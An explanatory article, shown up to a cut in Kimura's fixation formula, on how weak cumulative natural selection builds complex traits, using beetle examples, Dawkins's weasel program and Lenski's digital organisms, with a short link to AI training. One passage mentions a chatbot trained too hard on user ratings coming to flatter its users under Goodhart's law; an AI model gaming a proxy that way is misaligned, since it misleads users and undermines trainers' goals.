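# How weak natural selection builds complex organs, and what that implies for limiting AI training step by step

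## What is cumulative selection, and what makes selection weak?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin set it out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings, down to organs as intricate as the eye. Selection usually changes a population very little in any one generation. The changes can add up to large results because each generation descends from the survivors of the last, and new variation arises among those descendants. Biologists call this cumulative selection. The way small steps add up also interests people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom hope to keep trained systems safe by limiting how hard each training step pushes them.

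### A population of beetles

Suppose 1,000 pale beetles live on dark bark, where birds hunt them by sight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each beetle has one parent and one copy of every gene (real beetles have two of each). A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences one or more traits, and a gene variant, or allele, is one of the forms of that gene. Mutations, which are copying errors and other changes in DNA, create new variants. A mutation in a single egg produces a beetle with a dark shell. The birds did not cause this mutation, and the same gene could have mutated in a way that made the shell even paler.

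A generation is one complete turn of the life cycle, here from egg to egg. Fitness, in the sense used here, is the expected number of surviving offspring over that cycle, which *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) calls absolute fitness. If the population stays the same size, the average pale beetle leaves one. Suppose the dark beetle, which birds find slightly less often, can expect to leave 1.01. Geneticists write this as 1 + *s*, where *s* is the selection coefficient, the proportional advantage in offspring that carriers of the variant have. Here *s* = 0.01. Because fitness is an expected number, a dark beetle that drowns the day after it hatches and leaves no offspring still has a fitness of 1.01.

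Suppose that shell colour varies continuously instead of coming in two forms, partly because of many gene variants and partly because larvae that grow up in the cold turn out darker. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on to their offspring, so it excludes the effect of a cold spring. Selection intensity is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population, in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around the average). If the parents that escape the birds are on average 0.1 standard deviations darker than the population, and heritability is 0.4, their offspring will be about 0.04 standard deviations darker than the previous generation. The rest of the parents' extra darkness came from the weather, so their offspring don't inherit it.

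Chance changes the population too. For example, a falling branch might crush six dark beetles and one pale one. Genetic drift is random change in a variant's frequency, which occurs because a finite population leaves only a chance sample of offspring. It can remove a useful variant or carry a useless one to fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it.

The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, written *N*e, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who saw in 1931 that parents leave very unequal numbers of surviving offspring through selection "or merely accidental causes". This inequality makes a population behave as if it were smaller. For one-parent, one-copy organisms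 like the invented beetles, Mergeay (2024), in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, gives the effective size as the number of adults divided by the variance in the number of offspring they leave. If most beetles leave none and a few leave dozens, so that the variance is 10, then 1,000 beetles drift like an ideal population of 100. The ratio of effective to actual size in this example is 0.10, which is about the average Mergeay cites.

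### When selection accumulates

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to a short list, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population will evolve by natural selection as long as it meets three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
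2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness.

Lewontin pointed out that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so offspring could resemble their parents through genes or through culture, and that it does not require a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Selection does not even require organisms. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules and occasionally made faulty copies. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled in one minute, so the mutant's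 advantage was large but existed only when the chemical was present.

Meeting the three conditions for a single generation is enough for a population to change, but not to build an eye. Two other processes, single-step selection and sieving, also select but are not cumulative. Single-step selection makes one choice from a set of complete random candidates and carries nothing over to another round. A breeder would be doing this if he assembled whole beetle genomes letter by letter at random, kept the best result, and began each new attempt with a fresh random batch, however many batches he went through. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates sieving with an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which gravel is poured into a tall cylinder containing a series of mesh grids, each finer than the one above, and only the smallest stones reach the bottom. No stone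 ever changes, and the smallest ones were already in the gravel at the start, so the process is not cumulative even though the stones pass one test after another. Weathering sorts granite in the same way, dissolving the feldspar and mica and leaving quartz to form a beach.

In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last, and new variation arises around them. Arthur restates Lewontin's conditions to make this explicit. A system must keep varying at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble recent ones closely enough for gains to carry over. The sieve fails the first condition because it generates no variation, and random search fails the third because it retains nothing from its earlier attempts. A beetle population in which colour made no difference to survival would fail the second, though its colours would still drift.

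Arthur argues that a single changing object can undergo cumulative selection without a population or reproduction, which is further than most biologists would go. Others, including Elliott Sober, hold that selection by definition needs a population. The dispute doesn't matter for the beetles, which form a population and reproduce.

When a variant spreads, a later mutation that depends on it is likely to appear sooner in an animal that can benefit from it. Suppose a second mutation, which occurs once in 10,000 births, gives a beetle a mottled pattern that hides it well, but only on a dark shell. If one dark beetle hatches per generation, the average wait for a mottled dark beetle is 10,000 generations. Once all 1,000 beetles are dark, the wait falls to about ten. Selection for darkness did not cause the second mutation, but it increased the number of beetles in which that mutation would be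 useful.

Philosophers disagree about how much selection explains here. Sober argued that selection cannot explain the traits of individual organisms. It explains why the population consists of dark beetles, but any one beetle is dark because its parent was. Neander replied that this overlooks cumulative selection, in which earlier rounds change which combinations are likely to arise. *The negative view of natural selection* (Birch 2012) also rejects Sober's conclusion, on the ground that his argument relies on a flawed test of explanatory relevance. The mottled beetles support Neander, at least on the point that matters for complex organs, because the combination would almost certainly not have arisen in the time available if darkness had not spread first.

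### What "weak" can mean

When biologists call selection weak they may mean that one gene variant has a small advantage. The dark beetles, with *s* = 0.01, are a case. Suppose they have reached 100 out of 1,000. The standard formula, which Arthur gives, puts the change in frequency over one generation at

$$\Delta p = \frac{sp(1-p)}{1+sp}$$

where *p* is the present frequency. With *p* = 0.1 the result is about 0.0009, so the dark share rises from 10 percent to 10.09 percent. That is less than one extra beetle. Drift in the same generation is far larger. With an effective size of 100, chance typically moves the dark share up or down by about three percentage points, or some 30 beetles. An observer who counted the beetles in two successive years would have no hope of seeing the selection. Chance has no preferred direction, though, and selection does, which is why the outcome over many generations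 depends on both. *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome* ties the fate of a variant to the product of effective population size and the strength of selection on it.

"Weak" can also mean that a trait accounts for only a small part of the variation in offspring number across the population. Some beetles leave twenty young and most leave none, mainly because of weather, falling branches and luck in finding a mate. If the variance is 10 as before, colour at *s* = 0.01 accounts for about one part in a million of that variation. Smith and colleagues loosely compare a variant's advantage to a signal and the random spread in offspring number to noise. They note that a wider spread makes a new variant more likely to die out early, whatever its advantage.

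These two kinds of weakness often occur together, but not always. If the dark shell's advantage were 50 percent, which any biologist would call very strong, and one beetle in ten were dark, shell color would still account for only about 0.2 percent of the variation in offspring number, because luck accounts for so much of it. The reverse can happen with a trait like body size. If larger beetles leave many more young, size may account for a large share of the variation. Yet hundreds of gene variants may each add only slightly to size, and the selection coefficient on each of them will be tiny. Measuring selection on a trait therefore does not show how strong selection is on any particular gene behind it.

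### What "strong" can mean

A result can be strong in the sense that it performs well, as when an animal sees sharply or a beetle's shell matches the bark almost perfectly. It can also be strong in the sense that it would be very improbable without selection. A result can be strong in one sense but not the other. If a storm carries pale beetles to an island with pale bark, they are well camouflaged on arrival, though selection did not produce the match. Fish that have just moved into a lightless cave still have eyes, which are useless there but would be very unlikely to arise without a long history of selection.

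Arthur calls a related measure search complexity. An adaptation is complex in this sense when a random search would take an extremely long time to find it. How long the search takes depends on where it begins, so lengthening an existing limb slightly is easy, while producing two limbs from none is very hard. Search complexity is different from intricacy, because a given string of 23 identical letters is exactly as hard to hit by chance as a given 23-letter sentence.

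The bits of selection in an outcome are the base-2 logarithm of how improbable it would be without selection. One chance in two is one bit, and one in four is two bits. A fair coin has one chance in 1,024 of landing heads ten times in a row, so someone who tosses coins all afternoon and shows a friend only a run of ten heads has applied ten bits of selection. If colour made no difference to the beetles, each of the 1,000 alive when the dark one hatched would have an equal chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire later population. The dark variant would then reach fixation one time in a thousand, so its fixation represents almost exactly ten bits. That figure is too high if several other mutations would have darkened the shell just as well, because some dark variant then had a better chance of reaching fixation.

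KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, generalizes the idea from single outcomes to whole sets of probabilities. It measures how far one probability distribution *P* has moved from another, *Q*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If *Q* is a fair coin, a bent coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has a divergence of about 0.03 bits per toss. The divergence is about 0.53 bits for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and exactly 1 bit for one that always lands heads. Ten tosses of the always-heads coin therefore have a divergence of ten bits, the same figure as for the run of ten heads. The figures match because, when selection leaves only one possible outcome, the divergence equals that outcome's improbability in bits. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The mix of colours in the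 beetle population is also a distribution. One generation of selection at *s* = 0.01 moves it from 10 percent dark to 10.09 percent, a divergence of roughly six millionths of a bit. Moving from 10 percent to fixation is a divergence of 3.3 bits.

Engineers who train AI systems use KL divergence as well. A system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs or actions, and training adjusts the policy step by step to raise a score. That score is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the trainers want. For example, they may want true answers but score each answer by the rating a person would probably give it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want when it is optimized hard. A chatbot trained too hard for high ratings may end up flattering its users. One proposed remedy is to optimize only mildly, as a quantilizer does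 when it picks at random among the better options instead of taking the very best. Training can also be made milder with a per-step limit, a cap on how far one step may move the policy from where the previous step left it. Such a cap makes each step small, much as a one percent advantage does for the beetles, but it does not by itself guarantee that the finished policy stays close to where training began.

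## Why do many small selected steps succeed where one random jump fails?

A random jump to a complex result has to get every part right at once, so the odds against each part multiply. If selection keeps each improvement when it appears, the parts can arrive one at a time, and their waiting times add up instead. Multiplying gives a total so much larger than adding that the difference is hard to appreciate without a worked example.

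### A phrase bred from nonsense

In the best-known example, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins asked how long a computer typing at random would take to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 capital letters and the space). The chance of typing the first character correctly is 1 in 27, the first two 1 in 729, and the whole line 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Getting the line takes about 133 bits of selection. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years to produce it by this method, which is called single-step selection.

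He then had the computer breed phrases. It started with 28 random characters and copied them repeatedly, with some chance of random error. It compared the copies with the target and bred the next generation from the one that resembled it most, however slight the resemblance. After 30 generations the first run had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and it hit the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run lasted about half an hour, and when Dawkins rewrote the program in a faster language it took 11 seconds.

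The number of generations depends on how many copies the program makes and how often it miscopies, and Dawkins gave neither figure. Wesley Elsberry's *The “Weasel” Saga* includes a short program that makes 250 copies per generation, with a 1 in 27 chance of redrawing each character, and it finished in 41 generations. The High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* describes a run that needed 1,240 generations to reach a 23-character version of the line, with ten copies per generation and an error rate of 1 in 100. Despite the difference in generations, the two runs tested similar numbers of phrases, 10,250 and 12,400. Those totals are the fair figures to compare with the 10⁴⁰ or so that random typing needs.

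Some later accounts, including Arthur's, describe a program that locks each correct letter in place once it is found. Dawkins's text describes copying with errors and choosing the best copy, and it does not exempt correct letters from the errors. In the phrases he printed, mostly from every tenth generation, no correct letter disappears once it has arrived, which may be where the idea of locking came from. A program without locks would produce much the same printout. In Elsberry's run, which has no locks, the number of correct characters in the winning copy never fell. At his error rate, about 36 percent of copies, or some 90 of the 250, are identical to their parent, so a copy that has lost a correct letter has almost no chance of winning.

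Elsberry also worked out what copying does on average. If the line has *L* characters, the parent has *C* of them right, there are *K* symbols, and the program redraws each character with probability *μ*, then the expected change in the number of correct characters in a single copy is

$$E = \frac{\mu (L-C)}{K} - \frac{\mu\, C (K-1)}{K}$$

The first term counts wrong characters that become right, and the second counts right characters that become wrong. The sum is negative whenever *C* is greater than *L*/*K*, which is just over one character for this line, so once the parent has two characters right, the average copy is worse than its parent. The line improves anyway because the program starts each generation from the best copy and discards the rest. Setting *μ* to 1 redraws every character in every copy, which turns the breeding program into random search.

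No single choice in this process is very selective. Picking one copy out of 250 applies at most about 8 bits of selection, so a run needs at least 17 choices to reach 133 bits, and Elsberry's run used 41.

### How the waiting times grow

To put the comparison into formulas, Arthur replaces the computer with a combination lock of 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z. The lock opens when the wheels spell the same line without its spaces. Let *b* be the number of letters on a wheel, *L* the number of wheels, and *p* the chance that a given wheel comes up right on one try, here 1 in 26. Unlike Dawkins's program, this model holds correct letters in place, which makes the mathematics manageable.

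If all the wheels must come up right together, the chance of success on one try is 1 in *b*ᴸ, so the average wait is *b*ᴸ tries.

Suppose instead that each correct letter stays put, but the letters count only if they arrive in order from left to right. The first letter takes 1/*p* tries on average. Each later letter adds an average of 1/*p* − 1 tries, because it sometimes comes up right on the same try as the letter before it. The total is *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1), or roughly *L*/*p*.

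If the letters may arrive in any order, all the unfinished wheels are in play at once. With *d* letters missing, the chance that one of them comes up right is about *dp*, so the wait for the next success is about 1/(*dp*). The early letters come quickly and the last one takes longest. Adding the waits from *d* = *L* down to *d* = 1 gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{L}\right) \approx \frac{\ln L + 0.58}{p}$$

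| Search | Average number of tries | 23 letters | 46 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters at once | *b*ᴸ | 3.5 × 10³² | 1.2 × 10⁶⁵ |
| One at a time, fixed order | *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) | 576 | 1,151 |
| One at a time, any order | (ln *L* + 0.58)/*p* | 97 | 115 |

At one try a second, the random search for 23 letters takes about 10²⁵ years, the fixed-order search about 10 minutes, and the any-order search a little over a minute and a half. Doubling the length of the phrase squares the number of tries the random search needs, doubles the number for the fixed-order search, and adds only 18 tries to the any-order search.

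A large population doesn't make random search practical for long targets. If *N* searchers guess independently, the wait falls from *b*ᴸ to *b*ᴸ/*N*, which still grows exponentially with *L*. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries can be expected to find a sequence of about 6 letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion tries each can be expected to find one of about 12. Random search can be faster than selection in small steps when the target is short and the population is large, but it loses that advantage as the target gets longer.

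*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) applies the any-order case to a whole genome. The "word" has 20,000 letters, one for each gene that evolution must replace with a better version. The paper estimates that a newborn human carries perhaps five new mutations in genes or in the DNA that regulates them. A million births a year therefore supply about five million such mutations, or 250 per gene. If one in 10,000 is favourable, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance per year of producing a better version, which is like guessing a letter from an alphabet of 40.

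If all 20,000 improvements had to occur together, the expected number of rounds would be 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 10³²⁰⁴¹ (the paper prints 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰). But as the paper points out, evolution does not discard a better gene for eye function when a better gene for liver function becomes fixed. If the population keeps each improvement while it waits for the others, the number of rounds grows only as *K* log *L*, where *K* is 40 and *L* is the number of improvements. The leading term of the paper's formula gives about 390 rounds, and the fuller version gives about 414.

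The 390 rounds are not a realistic duration. Each round in this example is one year's mutations, so the model would replace every gene in the genome in about four centuries. It assumes that each favourable mutation takes over the population at once, whereas real ones need many generations to spread, and Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that only some become fixed. Even with these corrections, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes, provided that each gene can improve independently of the others.

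### The case against the phrase program

Dawkins's program contains the target sentence before the first generation. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* (2003) records Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland's 1998 objection that choosing the sentence took intelligence, so the program cannot show what selection does without it. Choosing the target at random would not remove the difficulty, because a copy with five correct letters beats a copy with four only if the program can compare both with the target. Nothing in nature compares a beetle with what its descendants will become. Dawkins acknowledged in *The Blind Watchmaker* that the program is misleading in this respect, since evolution has no distant goal and selection depends on short-term survival and reproduction. The philosopher Dallas Willard also notes this concession in *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*.

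TalkOrigins replies that Dawkins meant only to contrast cumulative with single-step selection, and that applying his program to evolution as a whole misreads the book. This defence is fair, and the contrast holds. Breeding is fast because the program rewards phrases that are only partly right. The target alone cannot explain the speed, because the random search has the same target and fails to reach it.

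The more serious problem with Dawkins's program is that it rewards partial matches, although METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL is no more useful to a reader than any other string of nonsense. If the program rewarded only the complete sentence, all the copies in every generation would tie at zero, and it would have nothing to select. Critics of Darwin have long argued that partial versions are useless in nature too. C. E. Raven, for instance, held that the cuckoo's way of life depends on several habits that are useless separately, such as the mother laying in other birds' nests and the chick throwing out the host's young. Dawkins answered that this is untrue, and that a rudimentary version of such a system is better than none. He may well be right, but that depends on facts about cuckoos and their hosts, which a program about letters cannot supply.

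Mind Matters' *Dawkins' Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* argues that selection can make evolution impossible, because there is usually more than one good way to do something. The article gives the program two targets, the original line and "it looks like a weasel to me", and awards a point for each letter that matches either. One run ended with "it hooks it e a wkesel easel". The two phrases differ at 25 of their 28 positions, so if each position settles on one or the other at random, the chance of getting a given phrase intact is about 1 in 34 million.

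The scoring rule causes this result because it gives a mixture of the two phrases full marks, whereas a wing that was half bird and half bat would not fly as well as either. A program that scored each copy by its resemblance to the closer phrase would settle on one phrase. The article also mistakes Dawkins's 40 or so generations for 40 queries, when each generation tests many phrases. It does identify a real weakness in the phrase program, which values every letter separately even though the value of one part of a sentence or a wing depends on the others. Wilf and Ewens make the same simplification for genes.

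### An experiment with digital organisms

A better test would reward only things that work, without prescribing the route to them. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran such a test in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space and processing time. Each genome was a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 needed for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Every population began with 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor and ran for roughly 16,000 ancestral generations. Copying mistakes altered, inserted or deleted instructions, and every new organism replaced an existing one.

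An organism could speed itself up by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU, takes two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation among the 26 instructions was the simpler *nand*, and EQU requires at least five *nand* operations in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Unlike the phrase program, this system gave no credit for an output with even one wrong digit out of 32. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

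When simpler functions were also rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, although they tested more genomes on average, about 21.5 million each against 12.2 million. Neither group tested more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length. Some populations in the first group succeeded because the simpler functions were rewarded, so selection preserved their components until a later mutation could use them.

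No particular simpler function was essential. In a third set of experiments, the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, testing 36 combinations with ten populations each. At least one population evolved EQU under every combination, and 124 of the 360 did so overall. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every function was rewarded. Each simpler function was also missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the first organisms to perform EQU. Selection could evidently produce EQU by many routes, and the populations that evolved it took between 51 and 721 mutational steps.

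The computer kept a complete record of ancestry, so Lenski and colleagues could also examine the last step to EQU. In 19 of the 23 populations, a single mutation separated the first organism that performed EQU from its parent, and in the other four a double mutation did. In the population they studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. All but one of the 35 were already in place before the last step, so EQU had not appeared in one jump. Of the 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. A system that fails when it loses any single part can therefore arise gradually, if its parts had other uses first.

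Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in that population, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last mutation before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simple functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the descendant that performed EQU, EQU disappeared. The last mutation before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of these EQU depended on it.

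Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They answered, correctly, that this is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". But whether small steps accumulate depends on whether useful intermediates exist, and only evidence about real organs can show whether their ancestors passed through such intermediates. Selection in the experiment was also very strong. Doubling an organism's speed corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 1, a hundred times that of the dark beetle in the earlier example, so the result provides little evidence about how well accumulation works when each advantage is one percent.

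### When the path fails

Arthur uses a word puzzle to show how the requirement for useful intermediates restricts the route. The aim is to change HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters will do along the way, four changes are enough:

HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL

If every step has to be an English word, that route is closed, and the shortest one Arthur gives takes five:

HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL

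The third letter has to change from A to L and then from L to I, because every step must produce a word. For some pairs of words this detour is extremely long, and for others there is no route. In biology, every step must instead produce viable offspring. Arthur's fixed-order formula describes the worst case in which a route still exists, where the steps can happen in only one order. Even then, the waiting time grows only in proportion to the length.

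Bacteria can resist certain antibiotics with an enzyme, beta-lactamase, that breaks the drug down. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in the gene for one such enzyme that together increase resistance about 100,000 times. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all ending with the same gene. But they found that four of the five mutations fail to raise resistance in some combinations with the others, and that as a result 102 of the 120 orders contain at least one step that selection does not favour.

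That leaves 18 orders, and many of those are very unlikely. Harvard University (2006), where Weinreich worked, estimated that about ten give bacteria a meaningful advantage. Macmillan's *Adaptive walks to antibiotic resistance*, a textbook figure, charts the ten most probable routes to resistance against the drug cefotaxime. Macmillan's *Cumulative Selection and Multistep Paths to Functional Change*, from the same textbook, concludes that because mutations arise in random order, a population may never reach the best version even though each of the necessary mutations occurs. Weinreich and colleagues also concluded that if selection can follow only a few routes, evolution should tend to repeat itself, and biologists may be able to predict it.

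Counting only direct routes may exaggerate the obstacles. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined variants of a protein that differ at four positions. Nearly a fifth of the variants it measured were lethal, and among the routes it traced that selection could follow to a better variant, a few accounted for most of the probability. But as the title states, indirect paths help. On these paths, as in the detour through TELL and TALL, a position changes to something other than its final letter before changing again. Weinreich's 120 orders leave out such paths because each mutation occurs once and stays.

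Biologists often picture the possible versions of a gene or genome as points on a landscape, where height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, so a population that can only climb cannot cross a fitness valley, a region of lower fitness between it and a higher peak. The mottled beetles would face a valley if a dark shell were a handicap without the mottling, because selection would then keep dark beetles from spreading. Populations can sometimes cross valleys, however. Lenski's digital organisms crossed one when the genome that had lost more than half its fitness acquired the mutation for EQU before competition eliminated it.

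Even without valleys, selection may take too long to reach a target. Computer scientists treat a problem as intractable if the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size, rather than as a power of its size. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, applied this distinction to a population searching for gene sequences that encode a new function. They found that on many fitness landscapes the search time is exponential in the length of the sequence, even when selection favours movement towards the target over a broad area. Elsberry's expression suggests why a slope may not be enough. The closer a sequence comes to its target, the more of its mutations lead away from it, and selection has to remove those mutations faster than copying produces them. A later section describes the error rate beyond which it cannot.

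A second theoretical result, from *Adaptation, fitness landscape learning and fast evolution*, concerns traits that share genes. The paper treats adaptation as a problem of combinations, because many traits evolve together and different kinds of cell need different combinations of active genes. In one version of its model, each trait is either on or off depending on the genes, and fitness is highest when every trait is on. The paper argues that finding the best combination of genes is computationally hard even in this simplified model, which leaves out embryonic development.

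These results rule out the general claim that selection can reach any complex feature if it has enough time. They are weaker evidence against the claim that selection built the organs that exist, because a lineage does not have to find the best possible arrangement, or any particular one. Lenski's populations reached EQU in many different ways after testing a few million genomes each. The theoretical results describe classes of landscape but don't establish which class the ancestors of a given organ were on. Biologists have to work that out for each organ by looking for intermediates that were useful when they appeared. The standard estimate of how quickly an eye could evolve, for example, assumes a series of small changes that each improve vision.

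## How does a one percent advantage spread through a population?

Unlike the improved genes in Wilf and Ewens's calculation, a real variant spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals, and with a one percent advantage this takes many generations. Most new variants are lost early, while only a few individuals carry them. A variant's chance of surviving this early period is calculated using probability, and its later spread is calculated like compound interest.

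### Compound growth

The simplest quantity to follow is the odds of carrying the variant, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. If 100 of 1,000 beetles are dark, the odds are 100 to 900. With *s* = 0.01, the dark beetles can expect 101 surviving offspring between them and the pale ones 900. The bark may have room for only 1,000 beetles, but if crowding kills dark and pale beetles at the same rate, the odds stay at 101 to 900. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*. If the odds start at *u*₀, then after *t* generations they are

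$$u_t = u_0(1+s)^t$$

ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a handout for a population genetics course, takes logarithms to turn this into a formula for time. Because ln(1 + *s*) is very close to *s* when *s* is small,

$$t \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{u_t}{u_0}$$

A new mutation starts as one copy among *N*, so its odds are about 1/*N*. When only one individual still lacks it, the odds are about *N*. The odds must therefore grow by a factor of *N*², which takes

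$$t \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. For the dark beetle in its population of 1,000, that is about 1,380. Read the Sequences' *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the limits of natural selection, works through some larger cases. A variant with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 875 if the population is five times as large. With a 1 percent advantage and a population of a million, it needs 2,763.

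Population size has little effect on how long the advantage takes to spread, because the time grows only with the logarithm of the population. At *s* = 0.01, making the population ten times larger adds about 460 generations, and a population of a trillion takes only twice as long as one of a million. Halving the advantage doubles the time in any population.

The variant's frequency changes little during most of the 2,763 generations. The variant takes about 1,160 generations to grow from one copy to 10 percent of the population, about 440 to go from 10 to 90 percent, and another 1,160 to displace the rest. In lecture notes, Barton (2016) plots the odds on a logarithmic scale, where they rise in a straight line with slope *s*. On an ordinary frequency plot, the same rise looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb, although the advantage stays constant.

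The formula also assumes that the population mixes freely. Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues (2014), in *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population*, analysed a population split into colonies that exchange migrants. If migration is frequent enough, the formula still holds. At the rarest migration rates in one range they studied, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 plus the number of migration steps needed to reach every colony from the one where the variant arose. Two steps therefore roughly double the time.

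### Why most favourable mutations disappear

The calculation so far assumes that the variant is certain to grow, which is reasonable when there are thousands of copies but not when there is only one. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the pattern of counts produced by many small, independent chances), a beetle with 1.01 expected offspring has a 36.4 percent chance of leaving none, compared with 36.8 percent for a beetle with exactly one expected offspring. The advantage barely helps the first dark beetle, and its line faces similar risks in the next several generations.

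The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 how often such a line survives. A mutant's line dies out if the mutant leaves no offspring, or if it leaves some and each of their lines dies out in turn. Let *Q* be the chance that the line survives indefinitely. For Poisson numbers of offspring, ICTS shows that this reasoning leads to

$$1-Q = e^{-(1+s)Q}$$

When *s* and *Q* are small, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − (1 + *s*)*Q* + *Q*²/2. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves *sQ* ≈ *Q*²/2, so

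$$Q \approx 2s$$

A mutation with a small advantage *s* has about a 2*s* chance of taking over, so one with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance and otherwise vanishes. The approximation fails for large advantages. For a 50 percent advantage, it gives a 100 percent chance of success, while the exact equation gives 58 percent. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* describes simulations that put a single mutant into a population of 250,000 and repeated each case 200,000 times. The results were close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it as *s* grew.

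Haldane's figure also assumes that the number of offspring varies no more than a Poisson distribution implies. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, proved a more general version for large populations, in which the chance of spreading through the population is 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number. If that variance is 10, as in the earlier beetle example, the chance falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

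In *Natural selection*, a chapter of a genetics textbook, Pritchard (2023) simulated 1,000 new mutations with a 1 percent advantage. He defines *s* as the advantage of having two copies of a variant, so each copy gives half a percent, and the expected chance of fixation, or spreading to the whole population, is 1 percent. Eleven of the 1,000 reached fixation. Most of the others never reached 1 percent of the population, but nearly all the mutations that did went on to fixation.

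Most new copies of a helpful mutation die out, which lengthens the wait for an improvement. Read the Sequences gives the example of a mutation that occurs about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If the mutation has a 1 percent advantage, it must arise about 50 times on average before one copy succeeds, so the wait is about 5,000 generations. That is longer than the successful copy then takes to spread through the population.

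The copies that succeed spread faster than the simple formula predicts. One mutant leaves an average of (1 + *s*)ᵗ descendants after *t* generations, but that average includes the 98 percent of lines that die out. The surviving 2 percent therefore average 50 times as many descendants as the formula gives, which saves about 390 generations at *s* = 0.01. Chance also shortens the end of the process by removing the last few carriers of the old form. Together, these effects reduce the time for a population of a million from 2,763 generations to nearer 2,000. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, also found that the older formulas are inaccurate near both ends, and that fixation times vary considerably even in very large populations.

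### When selection outweighs drift

Haldane's result applies to large populations. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula that covers small populations and harmful variants too. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of *N* has 2*N* copies, and Kimura's *s* is the advantage that each copy adds. A variant at frequency *p* reaches fixation with probability

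$$u(p) = \frac{1-e^{-4Nsp}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

A new mutation has *p* = 1/(2*N*), which makes its chance approximately

$$u \approx \frac{2s}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

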